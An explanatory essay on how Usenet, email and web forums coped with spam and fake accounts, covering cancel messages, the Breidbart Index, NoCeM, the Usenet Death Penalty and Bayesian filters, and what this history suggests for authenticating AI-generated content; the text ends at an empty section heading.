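# How earlier open networks survived floods of spam and fake accounts, and what this suggests for authenticating content in the AI era

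## Open networks, floods and what counts as surviving one

On an open network, strangers can send messages or post without permission. Examples include email, most discussion forums on the early web, and Usenet, a system of public discussion groups that began in 1980. All of them attracted fake accounts and spam (unsolicited bulk messages). Operators and users tried filters, blocklists, fees, signatures, reputation scores and closed membership, with very uneven results.

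Those results matter again because software can now write the messages. Generated content (text, images, audio or video that an AI model produces) is cheap to produce and fluent, and each piece can be different. Two of the proposed remedies are signed records of where a file came from, as in the C2PA standard for media files, and digital proofs that an account holder is a real person. Both resemble measures people tried on older networks, so what happened there is evidence of how they might fare.

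### How the three networks carried messages

A Usenet reader opened a newsgroup, a named topic such as sci.crypt for cryptography, and saw the messages, called articles, that other people had posted there. No company ran the system and no central computer held the articles. Each site kept its own copies and passed copies to neighbouring sites, which did the same. Engineers call this way of spreading copies a flooding algorithm. A flood of spam, by contrast, is unwanted material in such volume that readers or moderators cannot keep up.

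*Netnews* (Bellovin, 2024) describes the original design, which Bellovin, Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis worked out in 1979 as graduate students in North Carolina. Every article began with an identifier, made up of the originating computer's name and a serial number, so that a site could recognise a second copy and drop it. A "path" line listed the computers the article had already passed through, and no site sent an article to a neighbour on that list. Bellovin expected one or two articles a day, from at most 100 sites.

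To join, a site needed only one neighbour willing to connect with it. Refusing articles was just as easy. *Netnews Architecture and Protocols* (Allbery and Lindsey, 2009), the later technical standard, allows a server to reject any article for any reason.

Email goes more directly from sender to recipient. The sender's server contacts the recipient's server, gives a return address and a destination, and sends the message, which carries its own separate "From" line. The basic protocol, SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), does not verify that either the return address or the "From" line is genuine. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, still warns in a draft revision, *SMTP* (2025), that even "fairly casual users" can make a message appear to come from somewhere else.

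A web forum, by contrast, keeps its posts on one site, and the site's operator can delete any of them. Opening an account typically took a username, a password and an email address. Since email addresses were free, one person could open as many accounts as they were willing to set up.

### Why Usenet did not check who was posting

Engineers had seen the problem before Usenet existed. Thomas (1974), in *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail*, asked how a recipient on the ARPANET, the US defence-research network that preceded the internet, could be "certain" that a message came from the person it named. He proposed that each computer reserve certain connection points for its authorised mail program, so that the receiving computer could mark mail from those points as authentic. He rejected passwords, partly because every pair of computers would need its own, which meant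 on the order of N² passwords for a network of N computers. He acknowledged that the mark was only as good as the sending computer's control over its own users.

Usenet's designers knew of a stronger tool, public-key cryptography, in which each participant has two linked keys, one secret and one public. The sender of a message uses the secret key to compute a code from the text, called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if someone has changed even one letter. Truscott, Ellis and Bellovin had read about the idea in *Scientific American* and in the original paper on RSA, the best-known such scheme.

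The Usenet group could not work out how to tell whose key was whose. An article might arrive with a valid signature and a public key labelled "Berkeley", but a forger can make a pair of keys and attach that label as easily as Berkeley can. The usual remedy today is a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority confirming that a key belongs to a named party. A student at MIT had described certificates in a bachelor's thesis in 1978, but the group had never heard of it. Bellovin writes that even if they had, they had no means of running such an authority.

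They also considered a more modest check in which each site verified only its immediate neighbours. Bellovin's *The Early History of Usenet, Part VI* (2019) explains why that failed too. A forger could write a false path line that made the article seem to have started several computers further back. Any knowledgeable user could also run the underlying Unix command that handed articles to the next site, bypassing the Usenet software and any checks it contained. Locking down that command would have required changes that few sites were willing to make.

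On April 1, 1984, Piet Beertema, who worked at a research institute in Amsterdam, posted an April Fool's joke in the name of the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko, announcing that the Kremlin had joined Usenet through a computer called kremvax. Six years later a real site in Moscow did connect, and according to the entry *kremvax* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, some readers needed convincing that it was real. Their doubts were a mild false positive, in which people or software treat a legitimate message or person as spam, fake or AI.

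The designers decided not to build any authentication. "Promising false security is worse than leaving things insecure," Bellovin writes. He still thinks this was right for 1979, mainly because almost everyone on the network was a computer science student or worked for a large, technically sophisticated company, and a school or employer could discipline anyone who went too far. When Bellovin joined Bell Labs, a manager three levels above him greeted him by mentioning his angry posts.

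In *The Early History of Usenet, Part VI*, Bellovin adds that the choice was not necessarily right later. A larger network needs more management and has at least proportionately more people who mean harm. Wider access also brought in users whom no school or employer could discipline. From 1993, commercial internet providers kept connecting new users faster than existing users could teach them the network's customs. Bellovin estimates that waiting to see what went wrong and then fixing it had worked for almost 15 years.

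This is a designer's judgment of his own decision, but the kremvax forgery supports the technical half of it. It is less clear that authentication would have stopped spam. In 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 ARPANET users under its own name. The law firm that posted an advertisement to more than 6,000 newsgroups in 1994 also wanted readers to know who it was. A signature on either message would only have confirmed the sender's identity, which nobody doubted.

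### Who pays for a message

Sending a message to one more person costs almost nothing, but reading it, or even recognising it as rubbish, takes time. If a million people each spend two seconds deleting an advertisement, they lose about 556 hours in total. The seller bears none of that loss, and gains from one more message whenever p × v > c, where p is the chance that the recipient buys, v is the profit on a sale and c is the cost of sending. With a profit of $20 and a cost of a hundredth of a cent, the seller breaks even if one recipient in 200,000 buys.

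On early Usenet, recipients also paid in cash. Duke University's computer telephoned any site that wanted news if the site agreed to reimburse the cost of the call. Bellovin calculates that sending the source code of one communications program, about 120 kilobytes, would have taken two hours and cost about $20 per transfer at the speeds of the day. Most people would not have wanted the file, but they would have received it anyway if someone had posted it as an ordinary article. High prices kept volume down for a while. That restraint weakened as transmission became cheap, but the imbalance between writer and reader remained.

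Jon Postel, one of the engineers who shaped the internet's basic protocols, described the problem in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975). An ARPANET computer could not refuse selected messages, so it had to read everything that arrived to find what it wanted. Postel was thinking mainly of malfunctioning machines. He suggested that a computer count the unwanted messages from each source and, once the count passed a threshold, tell the network to block all messages from that source.

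The weak point of that rule is the word "source", because the rule works only while new identities are hard to get. Where they are easy to create, a blocked sender can come back under another name, or under a thousand names at once. A sockpuppet is an extra account run by someone who pretends to be a different person. A Sybil attack uses many false identities to gain influence over a system, and it can distort anything that counts accounts, such as votes, product ratings or lists of followers. On some social networks, spammers reportedly controlled millions of fake accounts. John Douceur proved in 2002 that a system can almost never rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority to verify identities.

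Signatures do not help much here. The course text *4.4 Spoofing/Authentication* describes a signed message as coming from "someone who has access to the private key", and that person may have stolen the key or may own ten thousand others. Signatures do provide continuity, because two messages that verify against the same public key came from the same keyholder, whoever that is. Bellovin now thinks that each Usenet article could have carried its own key and signature, though the extra length would have been a heavy burden at 1979 modem speeds. Readers can attach a reputation, or record of past conduct, to a stable key without learning the keyholder's name.

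### Four questions that people run together

People who ask whether a message is "authentic" may be asking any of four questions: who sent it, whether the sender is one real person, whether the file has been altered, or whether it is true or worth reading. A defence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. One early case is Mark V. Shaney, a Usenet "user" of the 1980s whose posts came from a program. The program chose each word from those that had followed the previous two words in a sample of other people's posts, and many readers believed a person was writing.

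| Case | Who sent this? | One real person? | Altered on the way? | True or worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital's advertisement, 1978 | The company it named | A company, acting openly | No sign of it | A genuine offer that broke the network's customs |
| The kremvax article, 1984 | Beertema, posing as Chernenko | One person under a false name | No sign of it | False, and a well-loved joke |
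| Mark V. Shaney's posts | Programmers, under an invented name | No, a program wrote them | No sign of it | Scrambled text that many took for a person's |

A check for alteration would have passed all three. It can also fail a genuine file, because a newspaper that shrinks a photograph to fit its website changes the data the photographer signed.

Knowing who sent a message still matters a good deal. In an experiment at Indiana University in 2006, 16% of targets gave their login details in response to a fraudulent email from a stranger, and 72% did so when the email appeared to come from a friend. Reliable sender authentication, which checks that a message was authorised by the domain it claims to come from, makes some kinds of impersonation harder, but it does not show that what the message says is true.

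Whether a message is worth reading depends on the reader as much as on the text. Brunton (2013) recounts in *Spam* how the computer scientists Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam defined spam as unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. They then tried to apply the definition to internal emails that US investigators had made public from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Stock tips, betting pools and religious bulk mail looked like spam, but on reflection they suspected that much of it was ordinary correspondence among Enron's staff. They could not tell from the text alone, because they also needed to know the relationship between sender and recipient.

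### Four tests for a defence

Staying switched on is a poor measure of survival. In March 2024 one commercial Usenet provider reported carrying 300 tebibytes a day, about 50% more than a year earlier, and Bellovin reports that a lot of the traffic is apparently music and video, often pirated. As a place for public discussion Usenet had faded by the late 1990s. Spam was not the only cause. Bellovin points to easier alternatives on the web and to a volume of traffic that neither sites nor readers could handle. A network can outlive the use that made it worth defending, so each defence needs more specific tests:

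1. Did readers see less unwanted material?
2. Could strangers still take part?
3. Whom did the defence wrongly shut out, and who gained power?
4. Did it rely on floods being repetitive or clumsy?

The amount of spam that readers see is hard to measure. Brunton points out that it varies with the internet provider, the provider's filters, the season and the time of day, so less spam in an inbox is weak evidence that any particular defence worked. Counting the messages a filter blocks doesn't solve the problem, since that number may rise only because senders are sending more.

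A network can also eliminate spam by refusing everyone it does not know. The IETF accepts that a mail server may reject mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its owner. But it warns that if sites reject mail too freely, they will threaten one of email's strengths, the ability to reach almost anybody.

Power tends to go to whoever has to pay the bills or decide what to refuse. Usenet had no formal centre, but a few sites with large telephone budgets became hubs. In Bellovin's account, these hubs effectively controlled which other sites could be on the network and what they could see. Their administrators, whom users nicknamed the Backbone Cabal, were the closest thing Usenet ever had to a government. The group dissolved after complaints that it lacked legitimacy. Bellovin still regards the hubs as crucial to Usenet's success, because without them the phone bills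 would have made it unaffordable.

How much of this record applies to generated content depends on whether the defenses relied on repetition. Allbery and Lindsey list repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical articles as one way to disrupt a newsgroup. Usenet volunteers learned to count these copies and request their deletion by sending servers cancel messages. Counting matching text doesn't work when a language model writes every copy afresh. Limits on how many messages an account may send, or how many accounts a person may open, don't depend on the text, so better writing doesn't defeat them.

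## How Usenet counted copies and cancelled spam

On April 12, 1994, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married immigration lawyers in Arizona, advertised on Usenet their help with the US "green card" lottery, an annual draw for permanent residence. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* puts the number of newsgroups that received the ad at 5,500, and other counts are higher. One surviving copy of Canter's *Green Card Lottery* (1994) went to a group for Macintosh enthusiasts and a general group for Ottawa, although the lottery excluded people born in Canada.

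Usenet let an author list several newsgroups on one article, which was called crossposting, and most newsreading programs then showed each reader the article only once. The lawyers' script instead posted thousands of separate copies, so a person who followed ten groups might see the advertisement ten times. Complaints repeatedly crashed the mail servers of the lawyers' internet provider, which closed their account within days. The lawyers later claimed to have made more than $100,000. In June they advertised again in 1,000 groups. But by then a programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, had software that deleted the copies within minutes, according to *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"*.

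### How a cancel message worked

Gulbrandsen's program relied on an existing Usenet feature, the cancel message. This is an ordinary article with an extra line at the top, "Control: cancel", followed by the identifier of the article to delete. It spreads from each site to its neighbours like any other article, and each server that accepts cancels deletes its own copy of the target. Under the standard by Allbery and Lindsey, a server that receives the cancel first remembers the identifier and refuses the article when it arrives.

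Usenet's cancel feature existed so that authors could withdraw their own posts. Skirvin (1999) explains in *Cancel Messages*, a guide for users and administrators, that an author's site administrator or a newsgroup's moderator could also cancel posts. Later, by custom, outsiders could do so too, provided they were removing spam, forgeries or a few other kinds of abuse.

Skirvin reproduces a cancel message from June 8, 1997. In it, Chris Lewis, the most prominent of the volunteers who cancelled spam, was deleting an advertisement for a photo agency from a group for recovering alcoholics. The message gave an address for complaints. Its identifier was the advertisement's identifier with "cancel" in front, so servers would have dropped a second volunteer's cancel of the same article as a duplicate. Lewis noted in the body that the same user had posted 1,041 copies, 503 of them that day.

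Lewis also put a fictitious site called "cyberspam" in the path line of his spam cancels. Sites don't send a message to any neighbour already listed in its path line, so an administrator who didn't want spam cancels could ask neighbouring sites to treat "cyberspam" as another name for his own computer. They would then never send him those cancels.

These conventions were voluntary, and a forger could ignore them. Usenet had no authentication, so a server could not tell who had sent a cancel. An older rule required the sender lines on a cancel to match those on the target message, but anyone could type in the author's address. Honest volunteers had to do the same to cancel spam, so Lewis's cancel carried the advertiser's address in its "Sender" line. Allbery and Lindsey dropped the requirement in 2009 because it had "provided no security" and had encouraged people who issued cancels to hide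 their identity.

A partial remedy came only in 2018, with the RFC Editor's *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles*. Under this standard, an article carries a hash of a secret. The hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. A later cancel reveals the secret, and the server checks that it produces the same hash. Both an article's author and the server that first accepted it can cancel it this way. A volunteer who never had the secret cannot, so the standard does not authenticate third-party spam cancels.

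### The Breidbart Index

If outsiders could delete other people's articles, they needed a rule about which ones. Lewis (1998), in *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines*, set out the one most volunteers followed. It used a formula by Seth Breidbart. Suppose someone posts k copies of a message, and copy i goes to nᵢ newsgroups. The Breidbart Index is

BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Each copy of a message scored the square root of the number of groups it was posted to, so two copies, one posted to 9 groups and the other to 16, scored 3 + 4 = 7. Anyone could cancel a message if its copies' scores added up to 20 or more within 45 days.

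Because of the square root, a crossposted article scores lower than separate copies sent to the same number of groups, which roughly matches how much each annoys readers. A single article crossposted to 25 groups scores 5, while 25 separate copies score 25 and cross the threshold. One article could never cross it, because it would have to go to 400 groups, which Usenet software did not allow. Canter and Siegel's advertisement, posted as 5,500 separate copies, would have scored 5,500.

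Lewis advised people with something to announce to post one article to at most ten groups, no more than once every two weeks. Four such articles in 45 days score about 13. Some administrators wanted a stricter measure, and an experimental version averaged the original index with the total number of groups. This raises the score of the 9-and-16 example from 7 to 16. Lewis reports that cancellers did not use the experimental version to decide what to delete.

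The decision did not depend on what an article was about. Lewis wrote that it made no difference whether a message was an advertisement, was abusive or served a "good cause". In January 1994, for example, an administrator at an Adventist college had posted a warning of Jesus's return to thousands of newsgroups. Under the formula, that message was the same kind of offence as the lawyers' advertisement.

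The rule was acceptable because it ignored content. Usenet had no authority that could decide which messages deserved to be read, and its users would never have agreed on one. But they could agree on a number of copies, and anyone who doubted a volunteer's decision could count them again. The rule also barred volunteers from deleting an article merely because they disliked it. Skirvin gives the usual defence, that it is not censorship to stop someone shouting through a megaphone in the middle of the night. He adds that the best guess at the time was that US law allowed cancels that ignored content but not those based on it, though no court had ruled on either.

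Some people rejected the argument anyway. Dave Hayes, who campaigned for free speech on Usenet, ran a server that ignored cancels and refused to pass them on. America Online and the search service Deja News did not honour cancels either.

### Forged cancels and signed notices

Volunteers soon automated the work with cancelbots, programs that look for articles matching a pattern and send a cancel for each. The programs also repeated their operators' mistakes automatically. Skirvin describes a spelling error by one operator, Richard Depew, that flooded an administrators' newsgroup for hours, and a misconfigured cancelbot that deleted all articles from Netcom, a large internet provider.

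Deliberate attacks did more damage. In December 1994 someone cancelled every message in alt.2600, a hackers' group, and then flooded it with thousands of new ones. Lewis built his own cancelbot while cleaning up. Skirvin blames the Church of Scientology for cancels of articles containing its secret scriptures, and notes that the cancels brought the Scientology newsgroup a large readership. In September 1996 unknown attackers sent tens of thousands of cancels, some under an antisemitic label, and Lewis reposted nearly all the deleted articles. Administrators shut down most of the news servers that let strangers post, because most such attacks came through them.

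Under NoCeM, pronounced "no see 'em", volunteers still identified spam but could no longer delete it. The issuer of a NoCeM notice lists the identifiers of articles they consider spam and signs the notice digitally, usually with PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a common encryption program. Each server administrator, or each reader with suitable software, decides whose notices to follow. Issuers can stay pseudonymous, as the tool's creator "CancelMoose" did, because an administrator only needs to know that a notice was signed with the same key as earlier ones that proved reliable.

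InterNetNews' *perl-nocem*, a manual updated in June 2026, describes a NoCeM program that runs on a common type of Usenet server. The program comes with no keys installed, "so nobody is trusted". An administrator chooses which issuers' keys to add and which types of notice to accept from each. The server can exempt particular newsgroups, and it can keep a backup of what it deletes so that someone can look for false positives.

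The drawback of NoCeM is that its notices have no effect unless an administrator sets up the server to act on them, whereas many servers accept cancels by default. Few newsreading programs support NoCeM, according to the Usenet Big-8 Management Board's *NoCeM*, so in practice administrators make the choice for their readers.

NoCeM's largest recent test came from Google Groups, a free website that let people read and post to Usenet. On October 3, McGuire (2023) asked in *somebody is flooding comp.lang.c with Thai spam* how to get rid of the messages filling a group for C programmers. Nine days later, a server operator reported in *Google Groups may finally get (effectively) depeered from Usenet* (2023) that other sites had offered the server 50,634 articles in one day, and that two-thirds of them (33,779) came from Google Groups.

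Several operators issued NoCeM notices in response. *NoCeM* (2024), a monthly guide posted under the name "faq", lists six issuers. One dealt with bot-generated pseudo-discussions as well as drug and casino advertisements from Google Groups. Another offered notices only against the Thai flood. A third graded its notices by the risk of false positives, and the guide warns that in a French politics group the riskier grades "could be seen as censorship".

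Those graded notices relied on SpamAssassin, a program that scores messages partly by their wording, so they broke the old rule against judging content. This does less harm in an advisory system than in one that deletes messages globally, because a server's operator who distrusts the grades can ignore them. But what readers see then depends on which server they use. In November 2023, a member of *comp.text.tex*, the newsgroup for the typesetting program TeX, complained that spam was overwhelming the group. Fenn (2023) replied there that Usenet providers had already been filtering and sending NoCeM notices for weeks.

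### Punishing whole providers

Some administrators gave up sorting good articles from bad and refused everything from Google Groups. Usenet's old name for cutting off a whole site was the Usenet Death Penalty. In its passive form, each administrator who agrees stops accepting the site's articles. In the active form, volunteers cancel every article from the site, wherever it has spread. Skirvin describes a procedure of warnings, public discussion and a week's notice, and judges the active penalty "more politically than technically effective".

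On August 1, 1997, a coalition of administrators imposed the active penalty on UUNET, then the world's largest internet provider by its own account. They began cancelling everything posted from its dial-up accounts, whether or not it was spam. Tech Monitor reported that between a third and a half of all Usenet spam had recently come through UUNET. In a Reuters report published by CNN as *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997), the coalition's spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, said the aim was to make customers demand better service. Hayes called the penalty the worst act of censorship the internet had yet seen.

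Four days later UUNET (1997) announced tougher measures against spam and, in the same release, called the penalty illegal. It blamed the spam on a small number of users, mostly customers of companies that resold its service. Its news servers would now reject articles from people whose identity UUNET could not authenticate. For the time being, this meant individual dial-up customers could not post through those servers at all, so the new rule blocked many of the same people as the penalty.

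The coalition lifted the penalty that week, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam. McClain-Furmansky offered several explanations in *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997): UUNET had acted, its users had shown restraint, other sites had been cancelling and filtering heavily, and spammers had moved to other providers. If spammers did move, some of the spam that disappeared from UUNET was being sent from elsewhere.

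Netcom gave in before the penalty began. It had closed Canter's account in 1994 after he announced plans to keep advertising, but by early 1998 it was one of the three largest sources of Usenet spam. Doug Mackall, the activist who posted a warning on February 13, said that fewer than half a dozen customers were sending between 20,000 and 40,000 copies a day. Netcom had 500,000 customers, many of whom used Usenet. A vice president said the company took the threat "very seriously", and it installed software to block the bulk advertisers. By February 23, Mackall said in InternetNews' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998), Netcom was no longer among the top 20 sources.

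Later threats had similar results. The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) reported early estimates that spam from the broadband company Excite@Home had fallen in January 2000 to a tenth of its level a week before. In May 2002 the British service blueyonder went further and stopped its own subscribers' articles from reaching other providers six days before its penalty was due. The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002) observed that this amounted to blueyonder imposing the penalty on itself.

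Some of these figures came from campaigners, and none show whether the spammers stopped or went elsewhere. Still, Netcom and Excite@Home improved within days of a threat, after complaints had long achieved little. The threat was probably responsible for much of the improvement. It worked because these companies had paying customers who would be angry to lose Usenet.

Google had little to lose by comparison, since it charged nothing for Google Groups, and Usenet was a small part of that service. The operator who published the October 2023 figures complained that Google ignored reports of abuse. That month, an administrator called for a general block on Google Groups in *UDP Google GRoups* (2023), a thread on the mailing list for the main Usenet server software. Russ Allbery, who works on that software and on the Usenet standard, refused to include punitive rules in the software's default settings.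 He called the subject "a bottomless pit of arguments and stress and confrontation". Each server's operator had to decide whether to block Google Groups, as Fenn (2023) explained to puzzled readers that November.

### The cancellers' strike

Cancelling made newsgroups more readable, but it did not reduce the load on servers, because removing each spam article took another message. On the day the UUNET penalty began, one administrator's system handled a million messages for the first time. He estimated that 40% were spam, 40% were cancels and 20% were legitimate.

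The volunteers also came to feel that they were subsidising the providers. Lewis complained that more and more sites were turning cancels off while still depending on the cancellers. Such a site could still get a cleaner feed because a neighbouring site that honoured cancels would delete some of the spam before passing the rest along. On April 3, 1998, Lewis's group stopped work for "an indefinite period" to force providers to control their own users, according to InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*, which predicted slow servers and possibly crashes.

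The strike was a poor natural experiment for measuring how much cancelling had helped. Servers that used NoCeM were likely to notice no change, and those with good filters of their own had some protection. A site that ignored cancels would receive more spam only to the extent that its neighbours had been honouring them. Spam levels also varied anyway, so an administrator whose server suddenly filled up could not be sure the strike was the cause.

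Lewis said the cancellers' long-term goal was to put themselves out of business, but the strike did not achieve that either. His guidelines of November 1998 still describe cancelling as current practice. A year later Skirvin credited most of the work to a single cancelbot called Cosmo Roadkill. The system had been justified by its openness and public formula, but it now depended heavily on an operator who never answered complaints.

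### Why people left

On February 22, 2024, Google Groups ended its support for Usenet. People could no longer use it to post or follow new discussions, though the archive stayed online. Google said that legitimate activity had declined because users had moved to social media and web forums, and that much of what remained was file sharing, which Google Groups did not carry, and spam.

That explanation leaves out how much of the spam came from Google's own service. In *google groups going away feb 22* (2024), John Levine, who ran a Usenet server, wrote that many sites, including his, already discarded every article from Google Groups because picking out "the trickle of real ones" was not worth the effort. Every legitimate article posted through Google Groups was therefore a false positive at those sites. ZKM's *Network Shutdown* describes Google Groups as the last major free gateway between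 the web and Usenet. Since that gateway closed, newcomers have had to find a server and a program to read Usenet with.

Google is probably right to put migration first. Users were already moving to the web while volunteers were still cancelling as much spam as they could, and forums offered conveniences that would have attracted users even from newsgroups without spam. The traffic load was largely a separate problem, since a provider could save money by dropping the large film and music files, or Usenet altogether, regardless of spam.

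But spam and the appeal of forums are hard to separate as causes. In *Loads of spam on comp.lang.fortran*, a discussion among users of the programming language Fortran, one participant says that frequent spam in their newsgroup was "a major motivator" for creating the web forum on which they were talking. Spam gave people a reason to build forums, which then drew others who might have tolerated the spam. Levine wrote that once the world had decided that Usenet was dead, most of the other spammers left too, and the remaining newsgroups were "quite active and useful".

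### When every copy is different

Calculating the Breidbart Index requires knowing which articles are copies of one another. The simplest program computes a hash of each article's text and counts how often each hash appears, but changing one letter changes the hash. A program that allows for small changes breaks each article into short runs of words and measures how many runs two articles share, so it still matches copies when a spammer adds a greeting or swaps a product name.

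Neither method catches a thorough rewrite. "Register for the green card lottery before the June deadline" and "Applications for the US residence draw close in a few weeks" make much the same offer but share no run of three words. If a language model writes 5,500 such versions and a script posts each to one newsgroup, the counting program registers 5,500 unrelated messages, each with an index of 1. Even 290 versions would be enough to cover all 5,500 groups, with 19 copies of each to stay just below the threshold. In 1994 someone would have had to write those versions, whereas a model can produce them in minutes for very little money.

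Spam floods had already begun to vary in content by the time Google left Usenet. *STOP ransomware spamming in Usenet*, by the security company Cyjax, counted more than 385,000 malicious posts sent through Google Groups since May 2023 and found little overlap in their content. In the server figures from October 2023, a rule that rejected anything from Google Groups stopped 33,779 articles, while the checks for repeated copies caught 519. These counts are not quite comparable, because articles blocked by source may never have reached the duplicate checks, but they do show that the operator was relying on the Google Groups rule.

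Lewis defined a copy more broadly than any of these programs did. He counted articles as "substantively identical" if they advertised the same service, so 5,500 rewritten advertisements would still break the rule. If they all contain the same link or telephone number, a program can count that instead. But the bot-written pseudo-discussions of 2023 didn't have to sell anything, and a flood of opinions might share only a general point of view. To count those as copies, a canceller has to interpret each one, and can no longer claim to be judging only the volume. Twenty people who happen to agree can look just like one person who has posted the same view in twenty different ways.

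## Filtering messages by their content

Counting copies of a message fails once the sender rewords each one, but a program can still judge a message by its words, even if no similar message has arrived before. Some mail programs of the 1990s let users write rules, for example to delete anything containing "Free Money". *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) argued that users had to keep revising such rules as junk mail changed, and that the rules could only classify a message as junk or not, without indicating how certain that was. The paper's filter used mail that a person had already sorted into junk and legitimate to learn which features distinguished the two, then estimated the probability that a new message was junk.

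### A probability for each word

The programmer Paul Graham brought the idea to a wide audience four years later. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, counted how often each word occurred in each pile, and gave every word a probability:

p = s / (s + g)

Here s is the number of times the word occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same ratio for legitimate mail. A word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 100 times in the legitimate mail has s = 0.1 and g = 0.025, so p = 0.8. To reduce false positives, Graham counted every occurrence in legitimate mail twice, which lowers this word's p to 0.67. He kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word could decide the result, and gave words with no record a p of 0.4, slightly favoring legitimate mail.

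When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them with a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

Suppose a message has only three telling words, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The first product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. The result is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.016) = 0.9, the same as for the first word alone, because the other two cancel out. Graham's filter rejected anything above 0.9, so this message would just get through.

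The formula assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that each word is independent evidence. The second assumption is false, because a message that contains "sex", for example, is more likely to contain "sexy" whether or not it is spam. In Graham's mail the two words had spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, and the formula gives a message with both a 99.97% chance of being spam, which is too high. Graham thought it a great advantage that his filter produced "an actual probability", while SpamAssassin produced only a score. Sahami and colleagues, whose method was very similar, doubted that its probabilities were accurate and set the threshold for junk at 99.9%. The exaggeration does little harm in sorting mail, since a message only has to fall on the right side of the threshold, but it matters more if someone reads the number as the chance that a particular person is guilty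 of something.

Counting words turned up clues that nobody would have thought to write into a rule. One of the best signs of spam in Graham's collection was "ff0000", the web formatting code for bright red. The word "describe" appeared in none of his 4,000 spams. Because he programmed in the language Lisp, the word "Lisp" acted as "a kind of password" for getting mail to him.

### How well it worked

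Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then ran it on everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One was junk mail that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine business. In a separate test, adding about 35 suspicious phrases and 20 other features to the words this early filter used raised junk detection from 94.3% to 98.3%. The other features included whether the sender had a university address and whether the message had come at night.

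Graham first reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had produced no false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) reports that a later version missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month, and that his running total of false positives had reached 5 in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%. He distrusted that figure, partly because the sample was small and partly because he thought he could fix the filter to avoid some of these mistakes. The count also left out a few debatable cases. Another early filter, which looked only at the text and had very little mail to train on, caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. The difference in false positives matters most, because someone who gets 100 legitimate messages a week would lose one about every four months at Graham's rate and more than one a week at the other filter's.

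Four of Graham's five false positives were commercial or automatic: two newsletters, a notice of a delayed order and a party reminder. The fifth came from a person in Egypt who had written entirely in capitals, which made the message look to the filter like the advance-fee frauds then associated with Nigeria. Graham regarded this as a bug. It was also an early sign that this kind of error affects people whose ordinary way of writing happens to resemble spam.

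### Padding, pictures and the move to large providers

When Microsoft first shipped a filter of this type, it trained it on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good clues to spam for a while. As more people used filters, spammers learned to avoid those words and to pad their messages with innocent ones.

Some attempts to disguise spam made it easier to detect. In 2003 about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's web mail service, replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes that mail programs displayed as normal text. Legitimate senders almost never do this, so the codes became a sign of spam, and by 2004 spammers had stopped using them. Padding was harder to use as a sign of spam. Graham's filter used only the fifteen most telling words, so a block of neutral text had no effect on it, and a spammer would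 have had to guess which words were typical of mail from Graham's friends. But on a service where millions of people share one filter, a spammer can open an account and keep sending test messages to it until one gets through.

Spammers also put the advertisement in an image and surrounded it with harmless text. Mail servers were then too slow to extract text from images, so providers compared the images with those from known spam. Spammers responded by varying each image slightly, as others had varied the wording of Usenet articles.

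Providers responded by constantly retraining their filters and by using evidence that wasn't in the text. Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. Gmail relied on users pressing its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's account of Google's system from the late 2000s, describes how Google combined these reports with a running count of spam from each source. If a source had a very bad record, the system immediately labelled its messages as spam. Many users never pressed either button, so if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, most copies would enter the training data as good mail unless Google corrected for that.

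Graham was pessimistic about filters shared across a network, because spammers are good at getting past a fixed obstacle, and he wanted every user to have a personal filter. The large providers solved this problem by continually changing their filters. When researchers tested filters on old and new collections of mail, new spam was no harder to recognise than old spam, but a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail even a few weeks old. Spammers were apparently rotating their tricks more than improving them. This favours whoever sees a new trick first, which is more likely to be a provider with hundreds of millions of users than a university or a small company running its own server.

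Content filtering also favours secrecy. Gmail's engineers would have liked to sort the spam folder by score, so that users could find mistakes among the messages the filter was least sure about, but that would have shown spammers how close they were to getting through. People rarely feel the need to check their spam folders, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign that the filter makes few mistakes. But Graham had already noticed that as a filter improves, people look less at what it catches, so a legitimate message caught by mistake is more likely to go unseen, and its sender may never find out either.

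### How much spam there is

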